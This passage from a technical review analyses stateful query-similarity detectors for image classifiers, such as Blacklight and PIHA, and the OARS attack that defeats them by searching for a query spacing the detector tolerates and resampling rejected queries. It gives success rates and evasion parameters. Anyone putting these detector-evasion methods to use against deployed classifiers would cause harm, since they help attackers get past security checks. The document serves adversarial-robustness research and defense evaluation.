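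Easier tasks explain another part of the difference. The Boundary Attack, which dates from 2017, needed 14,720 queries in the 2019 study but only 680 in the 2023 study. In 2019 it had to reach one particular label within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. In 2023 any wrong label would do, and the budget was 0.05 in $\ell_2$ distance "normalized" by image size. If this means the root-mean-square change per pixel value, the total $\ell_2$ change can be as large as 2.8, which would allow every change within the $\ell_\infty$ budget and many more. When Li and colleagues ran a targeted version with the same normalized budget on an undefended classifier, it needed a median of 2,076 queries. The change of budget therefore seems to matter more than the change of goal, although the classifiers also differed.

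Better attacks explain the rest of the gap. Chen and colleagues had in mind an attacker who sees only labels and wants the classifier to output a particular one. HopSkipJump and QEBA match that attacker most closely. They needed 19 to 21 accounts, compared with 97 for the best attack of 2019, though with the looser budget. At a dollar per account, HopSkipJump costs about $23 per image.

Such an attacker can avoid losing any accounts. The detector cannot react to the first 50 queries in a history, so an attacker with 21 accounts can send 50 queries from each and reuse the accounts once the service deletes the old queries. If the service stores queries for 100 hours, even a single account would be enough to run HopSkipJump in about twelve weeks.

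A smaller $k$ would make bans more frequent. At $k=1$, an attack could lose an account every two queries, and HopSkipJump would need about 500 accounts. Feng and colleagues object that this would drastically increase the false positive rate, because the threshold that keeps the rate at 0.1% falls as $k$ gets smaller. This objection is weaker for unmodified attacks, because HopSkipJump's gradient-estimation queries are so close together that the detector would still catch them at a much lower threshold. Blinded queries would benefit most from the lower threshold, and the attacker could still divide the work among accounts whose histories the service never compares.

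## Blacklight: image fingerprints against an attacker who knows all but the key

Blacklight compares each query with earlier queries from all users, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading an attack over many accounts. Li and colleagues released a first version in June 2020 and presented the final one at the USENIX Security conference in 2022.

A detector with a shared query store must compare images quickly. When Li and colleagues put a million CIFAR-10 queries into one history, the 2019 similarity detector took 12 seconds to check each new image. Blacklight took 4 to 8 milliseconds, because it reduces every image to 50 numbers and looks them up in a table.

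### From an image to 50 hashes

A hash function turns data into a number that looks random and from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. The same input always gives the same number, but the slightest change gives an unrelated one, so hashing a whole image would find only exact copies. To match near copies too, Blacklight rounds the pixel values coarsely, then hashes many small pieces of the image separately.

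1. Quantise. Blacklight adds a secret random number, called a salt, to every pixel value on the 0–255 scale, wraps the sum round at 255 and sorts it into bins 50 levels wide:
$$Q(x)=\left\lfloor\frac{(x+\text{salt})\bmod 255}{50}\right\rfloor .$$
Each position in the image has its own salt, which is the same for all queries. A change that doesn't carry a value over a bin edge disappears. The classifier still receives the original image.
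2. Cut the image into windows. Blacklight lays the values out in one long row and slides a window of 20 values along it, one value at a time. The 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image give 3,053 overlapping windows. For ImageNet and MNIST the window holds 50 values.
3. Hash each window, together with a second secret salt.
4. Keep the top 50 hashes in numerical order as the image's fingerprint. Since hashes look random, this works like a random sample of the windows, except that the same image always gives the same sample. An attacker without the salt can't predict which windows it will contain.
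5. Compare. Blacklight flags the query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any single stored fingerprint. The service then rejects the query, whoever sent it.

In Blacklight, a lower match threshold is stricter. Li and colleagues suggest emptying the store of fingerprints every day or two, and the defender can draw new salts each time.

### How many windows have to change

Let $N=3{,}053$ be the number of hashes and $D$ the number that differ between two images. Li and colleagues bound the probability $\mathbb Q(D)$ that Blacklight flags the pair:

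$$\mathbb Q(D)\ \le\ \sum_{k=26}^{\min(50,\,N-D)}\frac{\binom{N-D}{k}\binom{D}{50-k}}{\binom{N}{50}} .$$

This sum is a tail of the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. The first image has $N$ hashes, of which $N-D$ are shared with the other image and $D$ are not. Its fingerprint is a random draw of 50 of these hashes, and the sum is the probability that more than 25 of the 50 are shared. The true probability of a flag is a little lower, because a shared hash can be in the top 50 for one image and just outside it for the other.

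The bound falls steeply, from about 99% when 1,000 hashes differ to about 1% when 2,000 do. *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Networks in the Wild* (Li, 2023), the dissertation of Blacklight's lead author, fits a curve that reaches 50% at roughly 1,495 differing hashes. Ordinary CIFAR-10 images differ from one another in at least 2,638 hashes, according to the same work. This gap keeps false positives rare, but it also lets an attacker's queries go undetected while they still look much more alike than two unrelated photographs.

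### How much noise that takes

A simple model gives a rough figure for the sampling radius at which queries start to pass. Suppose that a pixel value is equally likely to lie anywhere in its bin, and that the attacker adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ levels. A shift of $z$ levels carries the value over a bin edge with probability $|z|/50$, and the average of $|z|$ is $0.8\sigma$. The value therefore changes bin with probability

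$$p\approx\frac{0.8\,\sigma}{50}.$$

A window keeps its hash only if none of its 20 values changes bin, which has probability $(1-p)^{20}$, where $p$ is the probability that a single value changes bin. With $\sigma=2$ levels, $p$ is 3.2% and 52% of the windows keep their hash. The share falls to half at about 2.1 levels, or 0.008 on the 0–1 scale.

The model assumes that the values in a window cross their bin edges independently, that no value hits the limits of the pixel range, that Blacklight compares the noisy query with a clean copy, and that the bins are equally wide. The last assumption is false because wrapping at 255 leaves a sixth bin only 5 levels wide, and the extra edge lowers the halfway point to about 1.8 levels.

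Two gradient-estimation queries both contain noise, so they differ from each other by $\sqrt2$ times as much as either differs from the centre. Half their windows still match at a noise radius of about 1.5 pixel levels, or 0.006 on a 0–1 scale. However, to avoid detection, a query has to pass a comparison with every stored neighbour, and there are thousands of these in a long attack.

Without the salt in the quantisation step, it is a poor assumption that the values in a window change bins independently. In a flat patch of sky, all 20 values sit at the same place in their bin, so they tend to stay in it or leave it together. Noise of 2 levels would leave about 85% of such windows unchanged. A separate salt for each position spreads the values across their bins and lowers that share to about half. The salt hides the bin edges from the attacker, but it apparently also makes the fingerprint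 more sensitive to noise.

Measurements by Hooda and colleagues provide a rough check on the model. For the 50-value windows used for ImageNet, the model predicts a halfway point of 0.0034, but they found that detection worsened only above 0.01. They describe a version of Blacklight without the quantisation salt, so the flat-patch effect may explain why detection continued to work beyond the point the model predicts.

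### Unmodified attacks

Li and colleagues ran eight targeted attacks on four datasets, with a limit of 100,000 queries. The table compares the two detectors on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who continues after every alarm, changing accounts when necessary. ECO is a score-based search attack that doesn't estimate gradients, and Policy-Driven is a HopSkipJump variant with a network that learns which directions to try.

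| Attack | Coverage, 2019 detector | Coverage, Blacklight | Queries to first alarm, 2019 detector | Queries to first alarm, Blacklight | Success, 2019 detector | Success, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, scores | 1.8% | 98.3% | 52 | 2 | 97% | 0% |
| NES, labels | 1.3% | 98.7% | 52 | 2 | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary | 1.0% | 64.4% | 54 | 25 | 86% | 0% |
| ECO | 1.8% | 99.4% | 53 | 2 | 88% | 0% |
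| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 97.1% | 52 | 7 | 100% | 0% |
| QEBA | 1.6% | 96.9% | 52 | 6 | 100% | 0% |
| SurFree | 1.9% | 96.8% | 52 | 8 | 100% | 0% |
| Policy-Driven | 2.1% | 97.3% | 53 | 7 | 98% | 0% |

The older detector's coverage is low by design because it resets after each alarm. Blacklight keeps its stored fingerprints after an alarm and needs only one match to flag a query. No attack succeeded against Blacklight on the other three datasets either.

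Coverage alone doesn't explain the 0% success rates. HopSkipJump needs about 1,205 queries against an undefended model. If Blacklight let a random 2.9% of queries through, the attacker would get that many answers after about 42,000 attempts, well within the limit. By the same reasoning, the Boundary Attack would need about 17,000 attempts, yet it failed even with a limit of a million.

This must be because the rejections are not random. At HopSkipJump's usual radius, the neighbours of a boundary point hardly ever change bins, so Blacklight flags practically all of them however many the attacker sends. The queries that pass are mostly far apart. Li and colleagues similarly attribute the Boundary Attack's lower coverage to its slow approach to the original image, which leaves more of its queries spread out. An attacker who keeps the usual radius therefore can't complete even one useful batch.

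### Ordinary images

Blacklight flagged 0.37% of a million ImageNet photographs sent without clearing its stored fingerprints. Li and colleagues also sent it 80,000 Flickr photographs for each of 20 search terms. It flagged the same share on average, with a maximum of 1.01% for "snail". On stills from YouTube videos of celebrities, the rate was 1.74%. Dhash, an ordinary fingerprint for finding altered copies of pictures, flagged more than 10% of the Flickr images and 67% of the video stills.

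Li and colleagues removed exact duplicates before measuring these rates. Duplicates made up about 1.3% of the Flickr images and 5.7% of the video stills, and Blacklight would have rejected all of them. A service that receives many repeated uploads would have to handle them separately, for example by returning the stored answer.

### Noise, shifts and rotations

The first adaptive test is query blinding. Li and colleagues ran each attack 20 times per setting on CIFAR-10. The next table lists the success rates with added Gaussian noise alongside the bin-crossing model's predictions for a single comparison with a clean copy. Two of the noise levels appear only in an earlier version of their paper.

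| Noise (0–1 scale) | Windows surviving, model | Chance of a flag, upper bound | NES, scores | NES, labels | Boundary | ECO | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99% | 100% | 85% | 25% | 90% | 85% | 95% |
| 0.0005 | 96% | 100% | 80% | 20% | 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 100% | 60% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.005 | 66% | 99% | 15% | 15% | 85% | 0% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 44% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 45% | 0% | 5% |
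| 0.05 | 1% | nearly 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Blacklight detected every successful attack in the table. An attack could have a 90% success rate and a 100% detection rate because no queries were rejected in this test. Li and colleagues let each attack run to the end against the undefended classifier, then checked whether Blacklight would have flagged at least one of its queries. The 0% success rates for unmodified attacks come from a different experiment, in which the service rejected every flagged query.

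The noise test therefore doesn't establish how many of an attack's queries Blacklight detects. At a noise level of 0.01, an attack that sends thousands of queries will almost certainly trigger an alarm, even if most of the queries pass undetected. The evidence at this noise level is also thin, because a 5% success rate in 20 runs means that one attack succeeded. Feng and colleagues later confirmed that blinded attacks also had no success once Blacklight rejected their queries.

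According to the model, fingerprints begin to fail at about the noise level where most of these attacks have already stopped converging. Li and colleagues conclude that Blacklight withstands noise better than the attacks do. But the noise in this test hurts the attacks more than a wider sampling radius would, because the attacker does not use the information in the noise.

NES illustrates the difference. If blinding adds further noise of size $s$ to each query $x+\sigma\delta$, the answer also depends on that noise, but the attacker's formula ignores it. For a linear loss, this multiplies the squared random error of the estimate by

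$$1+\frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

With the usual radius of 0.001 and blinding noise of 0.005, the factor is 13.5, so the attacker needs 13.5 times as many queries for an equally good estimate. An attacker who instead drew $\delta$ with a radius of 0.005 would get equally distant queries without this error, since all the noise would count as part of the direction. The only drawback would be the bias from curvature. NES rarely failed at a radius of 0.01 in Qin and colleagues' experiment, but it failed every time here with blinding noise of the same size. The tasks differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

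Li and colleagues also shifted, rotated or enlarged each query by up to 10% (10 degrees for rotation), or did all three. Under each change, the Boundary Attack still succeeded 90% of the time and score-based NES 60% to 100% of the time, but HopSkipJump succeeded at most 15% of the time and ECO never did. Blacklight again detected every successful attack. This may be partly because there are few distinct shifts. If a CIFAR-10 image moves by whole pixels, a limit of 10% allows only 49 positions. A query that repeats an earlier query's shift is then nearly a copy of a stored image.

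All these figures are the same in the earlier version of the paper, which had no salt in the quantisation step. Li and colleagues probably ran the test before adding the salt and did not repeat it.

### Larger learning rates

Li and colleagues next increased the learning rate, more than a thousandfold for NES and up to a millionfold for HopSkipJump. The success rate fell to zero for NES and to 15% for HopSkipJump, while the detection rate stayed at 100%.

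It is unclear which number they changed. They say the learning rate controls the difference between adjacent queries during gradient estimation, which would fit the sampling radius, but the term normally means the step size $\eta$. If they changed the step size, neighbouring queries within a batch stayed as close together as before, and Blacklight was bound to catch them. If they changed the radius, a thousandfold increase takes the NES radius from 0.001 to 1, the entire range of a pixel value. The useful radii are far smaller, and we can't tell from a detection rate how many queries passed at those radii.

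### Waiting for the store to empty

An attacker can stop at each rejection and resume after the defender resets the fingerprint store. Li and colleagues ran this pause-and-resume attack 100 times per method on CIFAR-10. HopSkipJump was the fastest, averaging 1,092 resets for 1,121 queries, which would take three years with daily resets. The Boundary Attack needed 2,285 resets, and label-only NES needed 65,837.

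In effect, the attacker gets one answer a day. The 2019 detector would allow 50 a day per account, so an attack with the same number of queries would take about three weeks. Because unrelated images don't collide, the attacker could work on a thousand of them in parallel during the same three-year wait. The test used the attacks' ordinary settings, and the wait would be much shorter if a wider radius let half the queries pass.

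### An attacker who lacks only the salt

In the hardest tests, the attacker knows every setting, including the bin width and window length, but not the salts. The earlier version by Li and colleagues describes an algorithm for this attacker that makes the smallest change guaranteeing that a query shares at most $K$ hashes with any earlier query. On CIFAR-10, the accumulated changes exceeded the perturbation budget after 23 queries with $K=0$ and after 533 with $K=25$. Li and colleagues called the attack impractical because unmodified HopSkipJump needs about twice as many queries as the 533 reached with $K=25$.

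This conclusion doesn't follow, because the perturbation budget limits only the final adversarial example, and an attacker can send queries that exceed it.

The guarantee is also far stricter than evasion requires. $K$ apparently counts all 3,053 hashes, since the attacker can't tell which 50 Blacklight will keep. By the hypergeometric bound, two queries can share 1,000 hashes and still have less than a 1% chance of being flagged. The budget also allows thousands of queries that would pass, although their answers may not be useful. If the attacker changes every pixel value by a random amount of up to ±0.05, the model predicts that two such queries share about one of their 50 hashes.

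The final paper reports complete attacks instead of this count. Changing a pixel value by 50 levels moves it to another bin whatever the salt. The attacker therefore changes at least one value in every window by +50 or −50, using a new pattern for each query. Li and colleagues added these changes to the Boundary Attack, ECO and HopSkipJump. The queries got past Blacklight, but no attack succeeded on any of the four datasets within 100,000 queries. Li and colleagues explain that changes this large make the classifier's answers useless for finding the decision boundary. Blacklight contributed to this result only by forcing the attacker to make such large changes.

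But it did not have to force changes of that size. The algorithm uses the patterns with the fewest altered values first. A window of 20 has at most 40 patterns with one altered value, 760 with two, 9,120 with three and 77,520 with four, so most of the 100,000 queries would have about four altered values per window. On CIFAR-10 that is an $\ell_2$ change of about 4.9, compared with a budget of 2.8. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 has an $\ell_2$ norm of only 1.1, and under the model, two queries with such noise would share about four of their 50 hashes. The attacker also seems to have treated each altered image's answer as the original's, so the alterations acted as unrecorded error, as in the noise test.

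A weaker attacker, who doesn't know the bin width or window length, can work them out from rejections. The attacker sends two images with a small difference, sees whether Blacklight flags the second, and adjusts the difference by binary search. Without the quantisation salt, this also revealed the bin edges, and the attacker could then choose which pixel values to move across them. The resulting attacks succeeded on up to 25% of CIFAR-10 images and 20% of ImageNet images, and HopSkipJump did best on both.

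With the salt, the attack's success rate fell to zero. The attacker could no longer locate the edges and instead altered 5, 10 or 15 of every 20 values within the perturbation budget. Blacklight still flagged 78% of the queries, which is surprisingly high, because if five values in every window moved by 0.05 each, only about 23% of the windows should survive. Perhaps the attacker reused the same alterations, which would have made the altered queries resemble one another, but Li and colleagues do not describe this step in enough detail to tell.

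### Larger budgets and shorter attacks

Blacklight began to miss attacks when Li and colleagues allowed larger changes to the final image. They raised the budget on CIFAR-10 from 0.05 to 0.2, with 20 runs per setting, and then made the detector stricter by lowering the match threshold from 25 hashes to 15. Blacklight detected NES and ECO, whose budgets are in $\ell_\infty$ distance, in every run. The table gives the detection rates for the two attacks it sometimes missed.

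| Budget (normalised $\ell_2$) | Boundary, threshold 25 | Boundary, threshold 15 | HopSkipJump, threshold 25 | HopSkipJump, threshold 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 75% | 100% | 55% | 80% |
| 0.20 | 40% | 95% | 40% | 40% |

The stricter threshold raised the false positive rate from practically zero to 0.74%. In the bin-crossing model, it moves the halfway point for noise from 2.1 levels to about 3.6, so an attacker who widens the sampling radius would also need a radius about 1.7 times as large.

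At a budget of 0.2 it made no difference to HopSkipJump, probably because the attack can finish before it sends any closely spaced images. HopSkipJump begins by searching the line between two ordinary photographs, and Li points out that their average can already lie within this budget of both. For one pair of CIFAR-10 images, a ship and a car, the average is 0.149 from each. Li reasonably considers a budget of 0.2 too large for a meaningful test.

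Other short attacks sometimes escaped detection. Li and colleagues used two standard white-box methods to simulate an attacker who learns the exact gradient from each query. Blacklight detected every run of the first method, which took 6.3 queries on average, and 81% of runs of the second, which took 3.1. A more realistic attacker started from an adversarial example made on a substitute model. This reduced the number of queries NES needed to 1,473, but Blacklight flagged 99% of them.

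### The radius nobody searched for

None of these attackers used the detector's responses to choose a sampling radius. They added noise at fixed levels, raised the learning rate by huge factors or made changes large enough to guarantee a new fingerprint. But the attacker who worked out the bin width and window length by binary search could have used the same method to find the smallest radius at which most queries pass. This would involve sending a few neighbours, counting the rejections, and widening or narrowing the spacing. Starting from a range of 0.001 to 0.1, six halvings on a logarithmic scale would locate the radius to within about 7%.

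The salt doesn't protect against this search, because the attacker doesn't need to know where the bin edges are. The bin-crossing model suggests that half the comparisons between neighbours would pass at a radius of about 0.006 and nearly all at 0.014. These radii are close to 0.01, at which NES still worked well for Qin and colleagues. Feng and colleagues built an attack using this principle in 2023.

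## Oracle-guided rejection sampling: learning the threshold from rejected queries

Feng and colleagues call their attack oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling, or OARS. In computer science, an oracle is a system that returns answers without revealing how it works. Here the detector is the oracle, because the attacker learns from each rejection that a query was too close to a stored one. The attacker needs no information about the detector's features or threshold, and the detector stays active throughout the attack.

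OARS modifies existing attacks by adapting the spacing of their queries to the detector and by resampling, which means drawing a new query whenever the detector rejects one. Together, these changes raised the success rate of NES against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 99%, with an average of 1,540 queries.

### Searching for the radius

When a distribution can't be sampled directly, rejection sampling draws from a simpler one and discards samples that fail a test. The OARS attacker wants neighbours as close to the current image as the detector allows. It samples from the attack's usual noise distribution, with an adjustable radius, and uses the detector as the test.

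The method assumes that fewer queries collide as the radius grows. The attacker can then find the smallest tolerable radius by binary search:

1. Take the midpoint of the current range of radii.
2. Send a fixed number of neighbours at that radius and count the rejections.
3. If the share of rejections exceeds the tolerated collision rate, continue with the upper half of the range. Otherwise continue with the lower half.
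4. After a fixed number of steps, use the upper end of the remaining range.

For NES on CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues searched radii between 0.05 and 0.5, using ten steps of 20 queries each and tolerating no collisions. The table shows the first four steps against a hypothetical detector that rejects some queries at radii below about 0.2.

| Step | Range | Radius tried | Rejected | New range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
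| 1 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.275 | 0 of 20 | 0.05 to 0.275 |
| 2 | 0.05 to 0.275 | 0.163 | 3 of 20 | 0.163 to 0.275 |
| 3 | 0.163 to 0.275 | 0.219 | 0 of 20 | 0.163 to 0.219 |
| 4 | 0.163 to 0.219 | 0.191 | 1 of 20 | 0.191 to 0.219 |

Ten steps take 200 queries and narrow the range to about 0.0004. The result is less precise than that because the collision rate at each step is estimated from only 20 queries. If 5% of queries at some radius collide, a sample of 20 still has a 36% chance of containing no collision. The search can therefore settle on a radius at which a few queries still collide.

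Against Blacklight, the search probably went differently. Under the bin-crossing model in the previous section, almost no queries collide at a radius of 0.05, so every step would choose the lower half and the search would end at 0.0504, just above the bottom of its range. *AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) supports this with an independent rerun of NES with OARS against Blacklight on CIFAR-10. The first flagged query was number 597 on average, long after a 200-query search would have finished.

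If so, the search range determined the radius, not the detector. Feng and colleagues chose their ranges based on which values usually work on undefended classifiers. They estimate that choosing such settings takes about 1,000 queries, once per dataset. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know about the detector, but does need some idea of which radii suit the classifier, perhaps from experiments on a local model. Searching a range that started lower might have found a smaller radius that also passes the detector and gives better gradient estimates.

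Only Lee and colleagues report the noise levels at which the search ends when the detector sets the limit. Against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, the search settled on uniform noise of up to ±6.5 pixel levels for HopSkipJump and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4.0 levels for the Boundary Attack. Both have a standard deviation of about 0.015 on the 0–1 scale, close to the 0.014 at which the bin-crossing model predicted that nearly all comparisons would pass. On ImageNet, the standard deviation was about 0.018 for both attacks.

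### Replacing rejected queries

Once the attacker has a radius, a rejection wastes one query but does little other harm to the attack. The attacker draws a new direction at the same radius and tries again until the batch is full or the retry limit is reached. If the batch is incomplete, the attack averages over the answers it has, as long as there is at least one.

At a collision rate of 5%, replacing the rejected queries adds about 5% to the total number of queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* reports one such attack, a run of NES with OARS on ImageNet, in which 97.4% of the queries passed Blacklight and the attack succeeded after 3,075 queries. Blacklight flags about 98% of the queries that unmodified NES sends.

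Without the search, resampling would not help NES. A query in a new direction at the usual radius of 0.001 is just as close to the stored images as the old one, so Blacklight rejects it too.

### Step sizes and boundary searches

Like gradient estimation, the steps of an attack can produce similar images, so after a small step the new attack image may collide with the old one. OARS therefore looks for the smallest step that passes by testing random steps of different lengths. The attacker can do this before estimating the gradient because the detector reacts mainly to distance and much less to direction. If the real step then collides, the attacker estimates the gradient again and tries the new direction.

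A boundary search has the same problem in its last few halvings. OARS stops the search when the next image would come too close to the previous one. If a query collides anyway, the attacker goes back one query and accepts a point twice as far from the boundary.

The table lists what OARS adjusts in each of the six attacks.

| Attack | Gradient estimation | Step | Boundary search |
|---|---|---|---|
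| NES | Radius of the Gaussian noise | Step size | Not part of the attack |
| HopSkipJump | Radius of the sphere of neighbours | Step length | Stopping distance |
| QEBA | Same, with noise from fewer dimensions | Step length | Stopping distance |
| Square | Not part of the attack | Number of squares changed at once | Not part of the attack |
| SurFree | Not part of the attack | Size of the turn towards a new direction | Stopping distance |
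| Boundary | Not part of the attack | Length of the random step | Length of the move back towards the original |

For NES on CIFAR-10, the listed step-size range runs from 0.1 to 0.1, so there was nothing to search. If this is not a misprint, each step is twice the perturbation budget of 0.05. Clipping then sends every pixel value to one edge of its allowed range, and the sign of the gradient estimate determines which edge. Whenever that sign changes between rounds, the pixel value jumps by 0.1, or about 26 levels. A jump of that size crosses one of Blacklight's bin edges roughly half the time, so successive attack images would hardly ever collide.

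Stopping the boundary search early can leave HopSkipJump too far from the boundary for its gradient-estimation queries to cross it, especially on large images. If the search stops when its interval is as long as the sampling radius, the remaining gap can be up to $\sqrt d$ times the distance a typical query moves towards the boundary, which is 55 times on CIFAR-10 and 388 times on ImageNet.

The gap is usually smaller, because the search may stop anywhere in the last interval and the search line often meets the boundary at a shallow angle. NES avoids the problem because scores change everywhere, not just at the boundary.

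### A second detector with a shared store

Besides Blacklight, the image experiments tested a detector that Choi, Shin and Choi (2023) introduced in *PIHA*. It also compares each query with earlier queries from all users and rejects close matches, but its fingerprint describes coarse patterns of colour. As Hooda and colleagues describe it, PIHA blurs the image slightly and keeps only the hue of each pixel, discarding saturation and brightness. It adds up the hues in blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, then uses local binary patterns to record which of the blocks around each block have higher totals. Adding up 49 pixels cancels much of the noise in individual pixels, but PIHA rejects a query only if less than 5% of its fingerprint differs from a stored one, whereas an attacker has to change half of the fingerprint to pass Blacklight.

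### Results with and without adaptation

Feng and colleagues attacked 100 images in each setting, with a limit of 100,000 queries and the usual perturbation budget of 0.05. NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA were targeted attacks, and the other three were untargeted. The unmodified and blinded attacks stopped at the first rejection. Blinding rotated, shifted and enlarged each query, as in the earlier Blacklight tests. The query counts are averages over successful attempts.

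| Data and detector | Attack | Unmodified | Blinded | Resampling only | Full OARS | Queries, full OARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Blacklight | NES | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0% | 0% | 0% | 82% | 1,615 |
| | QEBA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% | 1,294 |
| | Square | 0% | 33% | 0% | 93% | 218 |
| | SurFree | 0% | 1% | 79% | 81% | 145 |
| | Boundary | 0% | 0% | 7% | 98% | 3,302 |
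| CIFAR-10, PIHA | NES | 0% | 0% | 2% | 83% | 1,646 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0% | 0% | 0% | 76% | 2,811 |
| | QEBA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 1,384 |
| | Square | 29% | 35% | 90% | 99% | 191 |
| | SurFree | 0% | 2% | 74% | 67% | 155 |
| | Boundary | 0% | 0% | 80% | 90% | 915 |
| ImageNet, Blacklight | NES | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |
| | QEBA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 37,924 |
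| | Square | 0% | 25% | 0% | 84% | 173 |
| | SurFree | 0% | 0% | 71% | 93% | 1,006 |
| | Boundary | 0% | 0% | 28% | 38% | 4,262 |
| ImageNet, PIHA | NES | 14% | 0% | 34% | 92% | 8,578 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 29,998 |
| | QEBA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 22,947 |
| | Square | 28% | 22% | 34% | 87% | 203 |
| | SurFree | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 1,892 |
| | Boundary | 0% | 0% | 35% | 46% | 1,278 |

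Repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment against Blacklight with 1,000 images gave success rates within four percentage points of these. On portraits of 307 celebrities, full OARS succeeded 70% to 100% of the time against the two detectors.

Blinding failed almost completely except with the Square Attack, and its success there seems to have had little to do with evading the detector. The successful blinded Square attacks took two queries on average, so the classifier misclassified these images almost immediately.

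Adaptation matters most for the attacks that estimate gradients. Averaged over the four groups in the table, NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA succeeded 3% of the time with resampling alone and 84% with full OARS, while the other three attacks went from 50% to 81%. Estimating a gradient takes a batch of queries close to one image, and at the usual radius nearly all of them collide. SurFree tries directions one at a time and can often switch to another after a collision, so it gained little from adaptation and did slightly worse with it against PIHA on CIFAR-10.

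The success of resampling also depends on the detector. On CIFAR-10, the Square Attack with resampling alone succeeded 90% of the time against PIHA and never against Blacklight, probably because one altered square leaves most of the image untouched. One square can change 5% of a PIHA fingerprint, but half of Blacklight's hashes rarely change unless the altered squares cover a large part of the image. OARS solves this by changing several squares at once.

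The approach also worked outside image classification. Against a detector for industrial malware, which rejects similar program files, five of the six attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time. The sixth, the Boundary Attack, succeeded 30% of the time. Feng and colleagues also attacked a Blacklight-protected classifier of film reviews, measuring distance by the number of edits to the text. The attack succeeded 78% of the time but changed a fifth of the words on average, which a reader would probably notice.

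### How firm are the weaker results?

The lowest success rate among the gradient-estimation attacks was 50%, for HopSkipJump and QEBA against Blacklight on ImageNet, but a later test found higher rates for both. Two other groups repeated parts of the experiment. The table gives success rates with OARS against Blacklight.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues | ImageNet, Feng and colleagues | ImageNet, Wang and colleagues | ImageNet, Lee and colleagues |
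|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 97% | – | 100% | 89% | – |
| HopSkipJump | 82% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 93% | 35% |
| QEBA | 98% | 98% | – | 50% | 73% | – |
| Square | 93% | 98% | – | 84% | 83% | – |
| SurFree | 81% | 92% | – | 93% | 87% | – |
| Boundary | 98% | 100% | 0% | 38% | 37% | 55% |

Wang and colleagues used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images, with the same budget and query limit as Feng and colleagues. Their success rates of 93% for HopSkipJump and 73% for QEBA suggest that Blacklight does not reliably prevent these attacks on large images. However, their task may have been easier. Their modified HopSkipJump took only 1,909 queries on an undefended ImageNet classifier, and they do not separate targeted from untargeted attacks.

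The Boundary Attack's weakness on ImageNet is better established. Wang and colleagues found that the OARS version succeeded on every image without a detector and on 37% with Blacklight. Feng and colleagues found almost the same share with Blacklight. The attack refines its result with ever smaller steps, which the detector prevents. It is unclear how well the attack could adapt, because Feng and colleagues list no search settings for it.

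The 0% attack success rates from Lee and colleagues need more caution. They attacked 20 images with a limit of 50,000 queries and do not state the perturbation budget. They report that HopSkipJump takes 20,000 to 24,000 queries even without a defence, whereas Wang and colleagues needed 265 on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. Lee and colleagues' attack therefore had a much harder task or a less efficient implementation. Chance alone can't explain the zeros, since an attack that succeeds 82% of the time would almost never fail on all 20 images.

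### A stricter threshold

A defender can respond to more widely spaced queries by flagging images that are less similar. Feng and colleagues express Blacklight's threshold as the share of hashes in which two images may differ and still count as a match. They raised it from 0.5 to 0.7, so that 16 shared hashes out of 50 were enough for a rejection instead of 26. Li and colleagues had tried the same setting against larger perturbation budgets.

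On about a million small photographs, the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. Every attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The distances between queries increased with the threshold, as expected from an attack that adjusts its spacing or replaces rejected queries.

This test covers only one dataset and moderate changes to the threshold. A stricter setting might be workable for a service with very few similar uploads, while even the default might be too strict for one that receives video frames. The theorems on false positives discussed earlier do not determine how strict the threshold can be for real photographs.

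Changing Blacklight's fingerprint did not help much either. Feng and colleagues made its bins 20 or 100 levels wide instead of 50, or its windows 10 or 50 values long instead of 20, resetting the threshold each time to keep the false positive rate at 0.2%. All six attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time against every variant. Differences between the variants mean little, because QEBA's reported success rate against the default settings is 86% in this test but 98% in the main results.

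They also replaced Blacklight's hashes with PHash and Facebook's PDQ, two fingerprints designed to recognise altered copies of a picture. NES still succeeded 99% of the time against PHash and 96% against PDQ.

### Two detectors at once

A defender can run Blacklight and PIHA together and reject a query if either one flags it. To the attacker, the combination is simply another detector with its own collision rate, so OARS needs no changes. On CIFAR-10 the success rates were:

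| Attack | PIHA alone | Blacklight and PIHA |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 83% | 81% |
| HopSkipJump | 76% | 67% |
| QEBA | 95% | 91% |
| Square | 99% | 95% |
| SurFree | 67% | 63% |
| Boundary | 90% | 89% |

Adding Blacklight to PIHA lowered the attacks' success rates by one to nine percentage points. Most queries that are far enough apart to evade PIHA apparently also evade Blacklight. Ordinary users' queries have to pass both checks, so false positives can only increase.

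### Hiding the rejections

OARS depends on knowing which queries the detector flagged. A service could hide this by answering flagged queries with random labels or noisy scores. Feng and colleagues discuss this defense but do not test it. They argue that an attacker could recognise random answers from their distribution, and point out that someone who sends the same image twice might get a wrong label without altering the image.

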